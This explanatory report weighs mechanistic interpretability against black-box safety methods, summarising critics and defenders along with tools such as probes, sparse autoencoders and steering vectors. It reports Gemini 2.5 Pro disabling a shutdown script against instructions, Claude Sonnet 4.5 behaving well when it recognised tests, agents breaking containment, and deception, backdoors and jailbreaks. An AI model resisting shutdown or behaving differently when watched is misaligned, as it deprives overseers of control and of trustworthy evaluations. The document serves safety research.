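# Does mechanistic interpretability make deployed AI systems safer, or distract from more direct methods?

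## What mechanistic interpretability is and what it is asked to deliver

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a neural network's internal representations and computations to explain its behaviour. Most of the work concerns large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The researcher Chris Olah coined the term in 2020, according to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024). An early definition compares the work to reverse engineering a compiled program, in which a programmer reconstructs readable source code from machine instructions.

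Many researchers entered the field because they expected it to make AI safer. Critics argue that the same money and talent would do more for safety in testing, training and monitoring. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer as largely untested.

### Why a network is opaque to its own developers

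A neural network turns an input into numbers, combines them with other numbers called parameters through many layers of arithmetic, and produces an output. Developers choose how many layers the network has, how many units are in each, how the units connect, and the rule by which the network learns. They do not choose the parameters, often billions of them, which an automated training process adjusts until the outputs score well. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) distinguishes the architecture that programmers specify from the structure that emerges in training.

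Developers can print every parameter and intermediate result, but these numbers are unlabelled, and a single behaviour may depend on a great many of them at once. Kästner and Crook define opacity as a lack of knowledge about the elements of a system that matter for a given purpose. By this definition, a system can be almost entirely opaque even to someone who can see all its numbers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in April 2025 that this lack of understanding is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology".

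Researchers found that when they stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, the image model CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability testing had given no reason to expect this. The explanation came from neurons the researchers found inside the model, which respond to both pictures and text. Kästner and Crook argue that once these neurons were known, the error was easy to explain and predict.

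### Activations, features, circuits and superposition

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes an input. Parameters stay fixed once training ends; activations change with every input. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the text arrives as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model keeps a list of *d* numbers for each token. Every layer reads these lists and adds something to them. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the list after layer *n* is a running sum:

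*h*ₙ = *h*₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + (Attn₂ + MLP₂) + … + (Attnₙ + MLPₙ)

Here *h*₀ encodes the token itself. Each Attn term is the output of an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and each MLP term is the output of a block that transforms information at one token. Transformers are open to this kind of study largely because of this sum, which lets researchers separate each component's contribution.

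A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a concept, such as "the colour red" or "refusing a request". Barez and colleagues set two conditions: the pattern must predict the concept, and changing the pattern must change the related behaviour. The simplest hypothesis treats each feature as a direction *φ* in the space of activations, so that

*h* ≈ *α*₁*φ*₁ + *α*₂*φ*₂ + *α*₃*φ*₃ + …

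where each *α* is the strength of one feature on the current input. This works for many concepts. It fails for some, and the literature contains a growing number of counterexamples.

Researchers have often found neurons that respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts, which makes individual neurons harder to interpret. One possible explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model encodes many more features than it has dimensions. A space of *d* dimensions can contain only *d* exactly perpendicular directions but far more nearly perpendicular ones, so a network can represent extra features with some interference between them. Superposition is still a hypothesis, and neurons that respond to several concepts can also arise in networks that have enough neurons for every feature.

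A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that together produce a behaviour. In the standard example, a language model given the sequence "ABABA" predicts "B" with the help of induction heads, attention components that search for the earlier "A" and work with others that attend to whatever followed it. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that even this well-studied example does not explain how the model identifies the input as a repeating pattern.

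### The main tools

A **linear probe** is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to detect one property, such as harmful intent. Researchers collect activations from labelled examples with and without the property, then fit weights that separate the two groups. Running a probe takes little extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

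A **sparse autoencoder (SAE)** is a network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features that people may be able to label. The training needs no labelled examples, and the largest SAEs have extracted millions of features. People or other language models then name each feature by looking at the text that triggers it. The rewriting is approximate, and some of what it leaves out is meaningful, since larger SAEs pick up concepts that smaller ones miss.

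A **steering vector** is a direction added to or subtracted from a model's activations to strengthen or weaken a behaviour. The activation *h* becomes *h* + *αv*, where *v* is the direction and *α* scales it. A common way to compute *v* is to take the average activation over examples that show the behaviour and subtract the average over examples that do not.

**Circuit tracing** tries to explain how a model produced a particular output. Researchers split the model's computation into features, trace which features influenced which others, and draw the result as a graph from input to output. They then test the graph by switching a component off or replacing its activations with those from a different input. Most current methods explain the choice of one token, and behaviour that unfolds over a long answer is much harder to trace.

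A **natural language autoencoder (NLA)** is a pair of language models, one that turns an activation into text and one that reconstructs the activation from that text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start both as copies of the model under study, then train them to minimise the average squared distance between the original and reconstructed activations. Their NLAs score 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where 0 means guessing the average activation and 1 means perfect reconstruction.

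That objective doesn't require the text to be true, so the researchers test it in other ways. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The NLA text at the line break mentioned a rabbit before the model had written the second line. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the text, turned the difference between the two versions into a steering vector and applied it. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the steering succeeded only about half the time. The same NLA text quoted a phrase about a white jacket that appears nowhere in the prompt. Such invented details are common enough that the researchers look for recurring themes in the explanations rather than rely on single claims.

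### Control, robustness and assurance

Someone who deploys a model wants three things from mechanistic interpretability beyond explanation: control, robustness and assurance. A method can help with one of these three without helping with the others.

Control is the ability to make a model behave as intended and to correct it when it does not. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a case involving Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and had been warned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. The team did not need to examine the model's internals to correct this. They read its written reasoning and found that it could not both finish the task and comply with the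 instruction. When they rewrote the prompt to give shutdown absolute precedence, the model complied every time.

A system is robust if it behaves as intended even on unfamiliar inputs or under deliberate attack. For example, Anthropic guards Claude with classifiers that screen for content related to biological weapons. A classifier that blocks a plain request but passes the same request in disguise is not robust. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company ran bug bounties from April to September 2026, rewarding outsiders who got past these classifiers, and used the results as a benchmark for its own automated attacks.

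Assurance is justified confidence, open to outside checking, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests (evaluation awareness) and behaved well when it did. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The DeepMind team, which recounts the case in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, cautions that such a vector might itself carry misaligned concepts and so produce the behaviour it seems to reveal, though they doubt that this happened here. In either case, the original 0% could not support a claim that the model was safe.

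### The direct levers

White-box methods read or change a model's internals. Black-box methods use only its inputs, outputs and written reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, draws the same line for monitoring at Anthropic. The alternatives that critics prefer are mostly black-box, and the name "direct levers" covers them here:

- Behavioural testing runs a model through prepared situations and scores what it does. Anthropic's tools Petri and Bloom automate much of this.
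- Red-teaming sets people or other models to provoke failures before real attackers find them.
- Safety training adjusts the parameters so that harmful or dishonest answers become less likely.
- Input and output filters block dangerous requests on the way in and dangerous answers on the way out.
- Reading written reasoning, also called the chain of thought, lets a monitor check the text a model produces while working towards an answer.
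- Access limits restrict who may use a model and which tools, files and accounts it can reach.

Safety training alters a model's internals, but it belongs on the list because its training signal comes from the model's outputs. The people who run it need no theory of how the model produces those outputs.

### The added-value test

A white-box tool can perform very well and still be useless. What matters to someone with a fixed budget is the gain over the best alternative:

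gain = best result with the interpretability tool − best result with black-box methods alone, both at the same total cost

Suppose a bank's chatbot receives 1,000 messages asking for help committing fraud, and the bank wants to catch them. Its existing text filter flags 940. A new tool that reads the model's activations flags 920, a detection rate of 92%, but the filter already flags all of those, so adding the tool catches no more messages.

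Suppose a second tool flags only 300 messages, at the same rate of false alarms, but 45 of them are among the 60 that the filter missed. The total rises to 985, so the second tool is the one worth having, despite its far worse score. But if the same money would have bought a larger text filter that also catches 985, the gain is again zero.

Published results seldom take exactly this form, though some come close. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (NLAs, 2026) reports on an auditing game, an experiment in which investigators try to find a flaw deliberately planted in a model. An automated investigator succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with NLAs, and less than 3% of the time with only other interpretability tools. This is a proper with-and-without comparison, but a full accounting would also include the compute NLAs need. Training one means running reinforcement learning on two copies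 of a language model, and each activation it reads takes hundreds of tokens of text.

The test measures a gain against today's baseline (the simplest or best existing method for the task), which limits its relevance to the long-term argument because baselines can change. Lindsey expects black-box monitoring to weaken as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. If that happens, a white-box tool could become more useful by comparison even if it didn't improve.

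### What counts as mechanistic

Whether interpretability passes the test depends partly on which tools count as interpretability, and researchers disagree about that. Saphra and Wiegreffe find four uses of "mechanistic". The strictest requires a claim about causal mechanisms, and a looser one covers any research on a model's internals. The other two are social. One covers work by the community that formed around Olah's programme and AI safety, and the other covers all interpretability research.

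Probes are the hardest method to classify. Researchers in natural language processing were using them by 2016, well before the term "mechanistic interpretability" existed. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes that the newer community adopted them and that many people now class them as mechanistic. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires researchers to study a model's internals and to make causal claims backed by intervention. A plain probe meets only the first condition until someone uses the direction it found to change the model's behaviour. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) is stricter still and accepts only explanations that are causal, falsifiable and about the model's actual internal structure.

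The DeepMind team sorts methods by purpose as well as by access, in a grid that *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* sets out:

| | Used to understand or explain | Used for something else |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Mechanistic interpretability | "Model internals", such as probes that catch misuse |
| Black-box | Black-box interpretability, such as reading written reasoning | Standard machine learning |

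Under this scheme, the steering of Sonnet 4.5 does not count as interpretability, because its purpose was control. Barez and colleagues, however, list steering among the interventions that make an analysis mechanistic, so two careful definitions can classify the same technique differently.

People who agree on every experimental result can still disagree about whether mechanistic interpretability works, depending on whether they count probes and steering vectors as part of it. Building a probe takes labelled examples and access to activations, and a steering vector takes little more. Neither requires an explanation of how the model computes its outputs. If both methods count, defenders of the field can point to the Sonnet 4.5 audit and to monitors that run on activations. Otherwise, critics can say that the practical successes came from simple statistics and that the more ambitious work on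 features and circuits has yet to prove useful.

For that reason, the rest of this report identifies the kind of tool that produced each result, whether a probe, a steering vector, an SAE, a traced circuit, an NLA or a black-box method. "White-box" refers to any method that reads or changes a model's internals, whether or not it involves understanding them.

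## The case that interpretability distracts from more direct methods

The most developed criticism of interpretability as a safety strategy comes from people who work on AI safety. Stephen Casper, who builds and tests interpretability tools, began a series of critical posts in February 2023 with *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I*. In August 2023, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught courses in AI safety, published *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025), added an argument based on the nature of complex systems.

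These critics don't all have the same target. Casper wants the field to produce better tools. Hendrycks and Hiscott reject attempts to explain a model from its neurons and circuits upwards, but they favour methods that read and change patterns of activity across many neurons, which looser definitions count as interpretability. Segerie doubts nearly all of it. Put together, their case has four premises:

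1. Interpretability has a poor record. More than a decade of research has done little to make deployed systems safer.
2. Whatever people want from interpretability, another method already provides it better or more cheaply.
3. Large models are too complex to explain briefly, and a brief explanation leaves out the rare cases in which failures tend to occur.
4. The people and money that go into interpretability would reduce risk more if they went elsewhere.

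The claims about interpretability's record, its substitutes and the work forgone for it are empirical. They describe the field at a particular date, so later results can overturn them. The claim about complexity is partly theoretical, and much of the case depends on it, because a young field with a poor record could still improve unless something about large models prevents it.

### The record

Hendrycks and Hiscott support the first premise with a list of methods that caused excitement and then disappointed:

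| Method | Early promise | Later problem |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation (2015), which looks for what excites a single neuron in an image model | Some neurons seemed to respond to one thing, such as whiskers | Neurons often responded to several unrelated things, and typical images were abstract and hard to read |
| Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that mattered most | The maps picked out what a person would consider important | In a 2020 paper, the maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the model to random values |
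| Finding the sentences that most excite one neuron in the language model BERT | The sentences shared a clear pattern | The pattern vanished when researchers used a different dataset (2021) |
| Circuit analysis of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters (2023) | DeepMind researchers found components involved in a specific task | The work took months, and the components did worse after a slight change in the task's format |
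| Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) | Features that people could label | SAEs did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent |

They conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". Their list fairly shows how often early results in this field have failed to hold up, but its items are not equally relevant. Saliency maps relate an output to parts of the input and don't describe any internal mechanism, so their failure is little evidence about circuits or features. The Chinchilla work did produce partial results. The essay's two versions also differ on a recent setback. In the newsletter version, they write that Google DeepMind deprioritised mechanistic interpretability in March 2025. In the version on the publisher's site, AI Frontiers, they write only that DeepMind's researchers deprioritised SAEs. The narrower claim fits what followed, since the DeepMind team kept working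 with model internals.

Better support for the premise comes from a defender of the field. Potts's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) answers sceptics point by point but grants that interpretability has "not really come close" to making AI safer. Potts credits the gains so far mostly to behavioural evaluations, adjustments to training and sound software design. The paper's example is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which became extremely sycophantic, flattering and agreeing with its users. People noticed the problem in the model's behaviour and found the causes by informal analysis. OpenAI then fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. As far as the public knows, nobody traced the problem to a circuit or a set of activations. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues similarly complain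 that people produce explanations, with SAEs and other methods, and then don't act on them.

Richard Ngo, replying to Segerie in a comment, objected that a poor record is the wrong way to judge a new science, since nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before understanding what it was. Ngo regards interpretability as the best available route to a principled understanding of deep learning, and thinks that is reason enough to pursue it. Another commenter, Abram Demski, agreed that existing work was unimpressive but did not see this as an argument against interpretability itself, because "we can just do better work."

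Segerie's post had already dismissed a similar comparison, with astronomy, as too general. Such an argument would justify almost any basic research, so it can't show that interpretability deserves priority over other work. Potts's list of once-dismissed fields, such as number theory before modern encryption, has a related weakness, because it includes only fields that proved useful. Still, critics need more than a list of failures to show that interpretability will keep failing. The sceptic in the dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* considers current work very far from useful but also thinks it's hard to be confident that a new field won't work.

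### What the tools let engineers do

Casper objects to how researchers measure success. *EIS II*, the second post of the series, argues that interpretability must eventually produce insights that help people design, develop or deploy models, and that anything that does so is "fair game". By this standard, mechanistic methods get no credit for being harder or more elegant. If an engineer can find a classifier's racial bias by testing it on more photographs, a circuit analysis that finds the same bias adds nothing.

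A well-known circuit study shows why Casper thinks a plausible explanation is not enough. Researchers examined how GPT-2 small, an early language model, finishes a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives a drink to someone. They described a simple procedure inside the model: find the names, drop any that appear twice, and output the one that remains. Casper then tried a sentence in which Alice reminds Bob that Charlie has a birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, so Bob gives roller skates to someone. Bob and Charlie both appear twice, so the procedure would output "Alice", but GPT-2 small correctly answers "Charlie". The circuit may be real, but it explains the model's behaviour only on the kind of sentence the researchers chose.

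Casper proposes three other tests for an interpretation instead. It could let people predict how a model will behave on unfamiliar inputs, guide an edit that changes the model's behaviour as intended, or let engineers replace part of the model with something simpler that does the same job. To apply the first test, Casper and co-authors hid 12 triggers in an image classifier, each of which made it misclassify pictures. The triggers did not have to appear in any existing dataset, so ordinary test images would not necessarily reveal them. People then saw the output of nine interpretability tools and tried to identify each trigger from multiple choices. Even with the better tools, they chose correctly less than half the time on average. They did best when the output of all nine was combined.

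This standard doesn't rule interpretability out. Casper approves of exploratory work, but objects to its taking up most of the field's effort and to researchers presenting it as ready for safety use. Casper called a study by Schut and colleagues (2023) possibly the most impressive interpretability research to date, though it made no system safer. They extracted new concepts from AlphaZero, a chess program, and taught them to skilled players, whose chess improved.

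Rohin Shah, who worked on alignment at Google DeepMind, wrote in reply to Segerie that practical tasks are a useful check on researchers, because someone who has misunderstood a model will fail at the task. But Shah had some sympathy for colleagues who worry that researchers focused on a particular task will avoid fundamental obstacles such as superposition.

### Whether another method does each job better

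The second premise is Segerie's main claim, that other methods are probably better for any goal people pursue with interpretability. Segerie tests this against a list of 20 possible benefits drawn up by Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, and names a more direct way to achieve many of them.

Some hope that interpretability will help predict what future systems will do. Nanda's example was the discovery that models acquire induction heads, the pattern-copying components described earlier, in a sudden jump during training. Segerie answers that researchers found the jump by observing behaviour. They were already tracking the model's error and its ability to copy random sequences, and interpretability only showed which components appeared at the same time. Similarly, researchers observed grokking, in which a network suddenly begins to generalise long after it has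 memorised its training data, and only later explained it.

Models can also be audited before release without interpretability. In 2023, auditors did this by questioning models and scoring the answers. Segerie points out that interpretability had not helped anyone find GPT's jailbreaks, the prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. To build trust between rival developers, Segerie would work on governance directly.

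Many people give detecting deception as their main reason for wanting to look inside a model. Segerie predicted that if DeepMind announced it had caught a GPT-style model deceiving people, it would far more likely have done so through ordinary prompting than through interpretability alone. Segerie also borrows an argument from the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger for why a search of the internals might find nothing. A model that would seize power if it could need not be thinking about doing so before the opportunity arises, just as a robot that cleans a factory has no plan for what to do in a jungle. In that case, reading the model's activations beforehand would reveal no such plan. With a behavioural test, researchers can present the opportunity and observe what the model does.

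That last advantage shrinks if the model recognises the test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did in the audit described earlier. Segerie also relied on a forecast that models would probably be unable to plan anything as complicated as a takeover without writing down their reasoning in English, where monitors could read it. Fabien Roger, who proposed this hypothesis, gave it a 20% chance of being true, while Segerie gave it about 60%.

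Around January 2025, Segerie reviewed the post claim by claim and attached confidence levels. Segerie rated the claim that other methods do better as "unsure" (30% to 70%), but still considered it basically right at the time and could not name a mechanistic technique that outperformed older methods at a practical goal on a realistic task. Segerie was not confident that this would last, and found steering and probes more promising than expected. The statement that auditing for deception with interpretability was "out of reach" now seemed a little too strong to Segerie, who suggested saying instead that auditing without interpretability was much simpler.

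Even if every substitute were better, it would not follow that interpretability is a distraction, because a weaker tool can still catch what a stronger one misses, as in the example of the bank's fraud filters. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda makes this kind of argument for working with internals, for example by steering a model so that it does not think it is being tested. This has different strengths and weaknesses from the rest of machine learning, so it adds to what a safety team can do. To rebut this, a critic would have to show that the white-box tool misses the same cases as the black-box one, or that the effort it takes would bring more improvement elsewhere. Segerie's post measures neither.

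### Why a list of features would not reveal danger

One ambitious plan for interpretability, called enumerative safety, is to label every feature in a model and check the list for dangerous ones. Segerie considers this plan doomed even if the labelling works.

A feature that responds to guns may mean that the model is planning violence, or only that it can recognise a gun in a photograph, which a security system needs to do. The feature's label is the same in both cases. Segerie compares features to atoms, because a chemist who knows how dangerous each atom is still knows little about the molecule they form. The abilities that worry safety researchers, such as skill at hacking or a model's awareness of its own situation, draw on many harmless parts. Situational awareness probably includes knowing the date, the location and what the user needs. Removing those features would make the model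 worse at its job, but if they are left in, someone checking a list of the model's features would find nothing to object to.

Deception could be spread out in the same way, with no deceptive part anywhere in the model. It might also depend on things outside the model, such as a recipe book that the system consults and follows. In the 2025 review, Segerie added that SAEs can miss backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off. An SAE learns features from the examples that researchers run through the model, so if none of them include the trigger, it will probably not show any feature for the hidden behaviour.

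Defenders conceded much of this. Demski agreed that enumerative safety, at least in the version Segerie attacked, was a bad idea. The argument works against an inventory of everything a model can represent, but it is weaker against a tool that records which features are active while the model gives a particular answer. Segerie distinguishes in the review between knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying. Recording the active features when a model makes a false statement may help separate these, which an inventory can't do.

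The review also mentions a result that surprised Segerie. Anthropic researchers had trained hidden bad behaviour into models, and simple probes on the activations detected when the models were about to misbehave, without anyone first listing the models' features. Segerie wanted to know whether the method would work on a model that nobody had trained to misbehave, which the experiment could not show.

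### Whether anyone can explain a large model

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that the field's disappointments share a cause, which is that a modern AI model is a complex system. It has a very large number of parts with many weak connections, and no single part displays its overall behaviour. Scientists who study such systems usually begin with the large-scale patterns. Meteorologists do not follow every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up the contributions of a person's neurons. People often can't explain their own choices either. A driver may be unable to say why they picked one parking space over the next, because many small influences produced the choice.

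They then turn to size. The parameters of an advanced model fill a file measured in terabytes, while a person can keep perhaps a paragraph in mind, which is less than a kilobyte. For a one-terabyte model the required compression is

1 terabyte ÷ 1 kilobyte = 10¹² bytes ÷ 10³ bytes = 10⁹

or a billion to one. If a paragraph really captured what the model does, engineers could presumably build a far smaller model to do the same. A shorter account can describe the main patterns, but it loses the long list of unusual cases that no simple rule covers. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that much of the model's complexity exists to handle those cases, and that they are often where the risks arise.

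A paragraph is a severe standard, and few researchers expect to meet it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who commented on Segerie's post, estimated what full success would look like. The explanation might be up to 1,000 times shorter than the model. Taking a model with a trillion parameters, at least one bit of information per parameter and 10 bits per word:

10¹² bits ÷ 1,000 ÷ 10 bits per word = 10⁸ words

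By this estimate, the explanation would run to 100 million words, or about 200,000 pages. Nobody could read all of it, but Greenblatt imagines people querying it like a database. Producing an explanation that long, rather than one that fits in a paragraph, would be an enormous engineering project, and Greenblatt thought the field was nowhere near completing one. Researchers' explanations typically accounted for so little of a model's performance that a far smaller model would do better.

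Language models handle sentences that appear nowhere in their training text, which is some reason to expect that they have a simpler structure than their size suggests. A polynomial with as many adjustable coefficients as data points can pass through every point exactly and still fail badly on the next one, because it has only stored the data. On this argument, a model that handles new sentences must have learned a procedure with a shorter description than its full list of parameters, perhaps in units other than neurons. But that description may still be far too long for people to understand. A chess program, for example, might contain thousands of memorised endgames that no general rule sums up. The description also may not use concepts people have.

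*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* defends the optimistic view that networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract. Hendrycks and Hiscott regard it as an assumption that networks contain such processes that humans can understand. The dispute is partly empirical, and researchers would settle much of it by explaining randomly chosen parts of a large model well, instead of the parts that happen to look clear.

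The comparisons with weather and psychology also have limits. Researchers can record every part of a neural network, rerun the same moment and change one thing at a time, but they can't do all three with the atmosphere or a brain. Segerie accepts that this makes the task easier than neuroscience, though still not easy enough. Potts adds that biologists have not given up on studying systems that nobody designed. Researchers who prefer to study systems at a large scale can also value the study of mechanisms. Kästner and Crook, for example, think that safety requires understanding how a system works as a whole, and they recommend mechanistic interpretability as the way to achieve this.

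Hendrycks and Hiscott would look for that understanding from the top down. They recommend representation engineering, which treats patterns of activity across many neurons as the basic unit and strengthens or suppresses them, as steering vectors do. One reason they give is that models often behave much the same when researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that the organisation of the parts matters more than any one part. If such methods count as interpretability, Hendrycks and Hiscott are arguing about where interpretability should start.

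The compression argument is also about explaining everything a model does, but many practical questions concern a single decision. No one person can know every line of code in an operating system, yet an engineer can trace a crash to one faulty line. Similarly, a language model might use only a small part of its knowledge to choose the next word.

Even one decision by a model can be hard to explain. The circuit found in GPT-2 small explains why the model predicts "Mary" rather than "John", but not why it predicts a name at all. A partial explanation can still be enough. Once researchers had found the neurons behind CLIP's mistake with the labelled apple, they could explain the error without understanding the rest of the network.

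The complexity premise is therefore a much stronger objection to some uses of interpretability than to others. Complexity does not prevent engineers from diagnosing a failure they have already seen, but it is a serious obstacle to assuring that a system is safe, because explaining a past decision does not show how the system will handle a rare case that has yet to occur. Behavioural testing has the same gap, since testers can try only a small fraction of possible inputs. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda expects neither approach to provide highly reliable safeguards for superintelligence and recommends using both.

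### What the same people could do instead

Useful work can still be a distraction if something better goes undone. Segerie was particularly worried about new researchers. At the end of ARENA, a June 2023 training programme in AI safety, 14 of the 16 projects were about interpretability. Ngo disagreed with most of Segerie's post but thought that, given such figures, people were "probably overweighting" interpretability.

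Segerie's preferred alternatives only partly overlap with the direct methods of testing, training and monitoring. They include benchmarks for dangerous capabilities and research on adversarial attacks, but also demonstrations that alarm the public, technical help for regulators, newsletters and courses. The overall aim was to slow AI development until people knew how to align it. Shah pointed out that someone with that aim should object to most alignment research, not just interpretability. Two of Segerie's complaints, that the results might also make AI more capable and that models might learn to fool the tools, apply to any technique for building aligned models. In the 2025 review, Segerie judged the worry about capabilities to have been mostly wrong.

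How much interpretability distracts from more direct methods also depends on what its researchers would do otherwise. Segerie thought the best argument for the field was its appeal to newcomers. Interpretability hackathons drew about three times as many participants as other technical ones. If these people would otherwise have gone into safety testing, interpretability is drawing them away from it. But if they would have stayed out of AI safety altogether, AI safety is gaining researchers, some of whom may later move to other work, as Segerie did.

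By 2025 Segerie believed that the recommended alternatives had advanced safety more than interpretability had. For example, Segerie thought DeepMind's and OpenAI's published policies on when a model is too dangerous to scale up or release had reduced risk far more than their interpretability work. Segerie was comparing the total effects of past work, but a funder deciding where to place one more researcher needs to know how much that person would add in each field, which neither Segerie nor Hendrycks and Hiscott estimate.

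## The case for deep understanding as a long-term investment

Some researchers want a complete or nearly complete account of how a model works, an aim that Barez and colleagues call ambitious interpretability. They can accept most criticisms of the field's results so far, because their argument is mainly about later models. They expect behavioural tests and other direct methods to fail once models are capable enough to hide what they are doing. Developing the understanding needed by then may take years, so they want to start before the work has practical benefits.

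### What a full account would be for

Researchers had tried for decades to explain particular behaviours of neural networks. According to Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Olah was unusual in seriously trying to understand everything a network does. Olah and colleagues gave a safety reason for this in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021; quoted by the pseudonymous blogger testingthewaters in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, 2026). Large models surprise their developers and users, sometimes years after training. If researchers could reverse engineer a model, they might explain known safety problems, find new ones, and perhaps anticipate problems in models not yet built. Explaining a known problem is the easiest of these, since researchers know where to look. Finding a problem that nobody suspects is much harder, and is the main reason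 to want a full account instead of a collection of partial ones.

In his April 2025 essay, Amodei compares a finished interpretability tool to a medical scan. A doctor uses an MRI to diagnose a disease, treats it, and scans again to see whether the treatment is working. A developer would likewise scan a model for flaws such as tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses to jailbreaks, then retrain it and scan again. Anthropic's goal was to reach the point by 2027 where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". Amodei was also willing to "bet strongly" that within 5 to 10 years interpretability would reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced AI.

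The essay gives some idea of how far there was to go. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. On that estimate, the share found was at most

30 million ÷ 1 billion = 3%

Researchers had also traced a few circuits by hand. In one, a model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The feature for Dallas activates a feature for Texas, which combines with the feature for "capital" to produce "Austin".

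### Why good behaviour leaves the motive open

A model may answer honestly because training made it honest, or because it expects correction when it lies. Amodei compares behavioural tests for deceit to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists, where the answers might be informative but nobody would rely on them.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is deceptive, in the sense that it behaves well only when it thinks someone is checking. A harmless model passes the developer's behavioural test 99% of the time. The deceptive model recognises the test, so it also passes 99% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the model is deceptive is

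(0.10 × 0.99) ÷ (0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.99) = 10%

The developer has learned nothing. Now suppose that a scan of the model's internals flags 60% of deceptive models and 5% of harmless ones. If the scan finds nothing, the chance falls to

(0.10 × 0.40) ÷ (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 4.5%

A better behavioural test could do nearly as well. If testers built a situation so realistic that a deceptive model passed only half the time, a pass would lower the chance that the model is deceptive to about 5.3%. The argument for looking inside models therefore depends on whether testers can keep building situations that models don't recognise as tests.

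Real incidents raise the same difficulty. In 2025 Amodei wrote that nobody had solid evidence of deception and power-seeking in truly real-world conditions. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that by October 2026 groups of AI agents from leading firms had broken containment and caused disruption on the public internet. A record of what the agents did can show the damage without showing whether they were seeking power or clumsily finishing a task.

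Models' internals contain information that their outputs omit. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes a technique for identifying the concepts a model is ready to put into words at a given moment. The technique uncovered reasoning and reactions that did not appear in the models' output. However, researchers still have to infer a model's motives from these concepts.

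Amodei also values interpretability as an independent check. In machine learning, developers fit a model to a training set and then measure it on a test set it has never seen. Amodei wants safety training to serve as the training set and interpretability as the test set. If developers trained a model to look good on an interpretability scan, the scan would no longer be good evidence. Even repeatedly scanning a model and adjusting its training in response would slowly leak information about the test. Amodei therefore advises treating the scan of an important model like a hidden exam.

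These arguments support looking inside a model, but not necessarily understanding all of it. A probe trained to detect deception could supply the scan in the example above. The case for a fuller understanding is that a probe detects only the property someone thought to label, while developers also want to rule out problems nobody has thought of. For example, developers currently discover a jailbreak only when someone tries it, and Amodei hopes that seeing a model's internals might let them block all jailbreaks systematically. To claim that they had done so, developers would need to cover nearly all of the model's concepts, far more than 3%.

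### What analysis has contributed so far

Potts, a researcher at Stanford who concedes that gains in safety have mostly come from elsewhere, makes a broader argument for theory. AI developers who see no need for it are, in Potts's comparison, like epidemiologists who see no need for genetics, or structural engineers who see no need for models of wind shear. Trial and error may be cheaper at first, but a causal theory also applies to cases that nobody has tried. Potts credits interpretability with several improvements to models:

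- In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to find which parts of an image influenced a network's answer. They used it to find a classifier that set a new record on ImageNet, a standard image benchmark.
- The discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, an alternative to the transformer that compresses earlier text into a memory of fixed size.
- Causal abstraction, which matches a network's internals to a simpler causal model, improved steering.
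- Register tokens, extra inputs that carry no part of the picture, improved transformers that process images.
- Studies of how transformers keep track of word order led to schemes that help current models handle very long texts.

Potts uses the last example to answer the "bitter lesson", Rich Sutton's argument that simple methods given more computing power eventually beat systems built on human knowledge. If Sutton is right, improvements from interpretability might not last. But a larger version of the original word-order scheme would not have been enough for today's long texts. Researchers had to find out where it failed, and their replacement was simple enough to scale.

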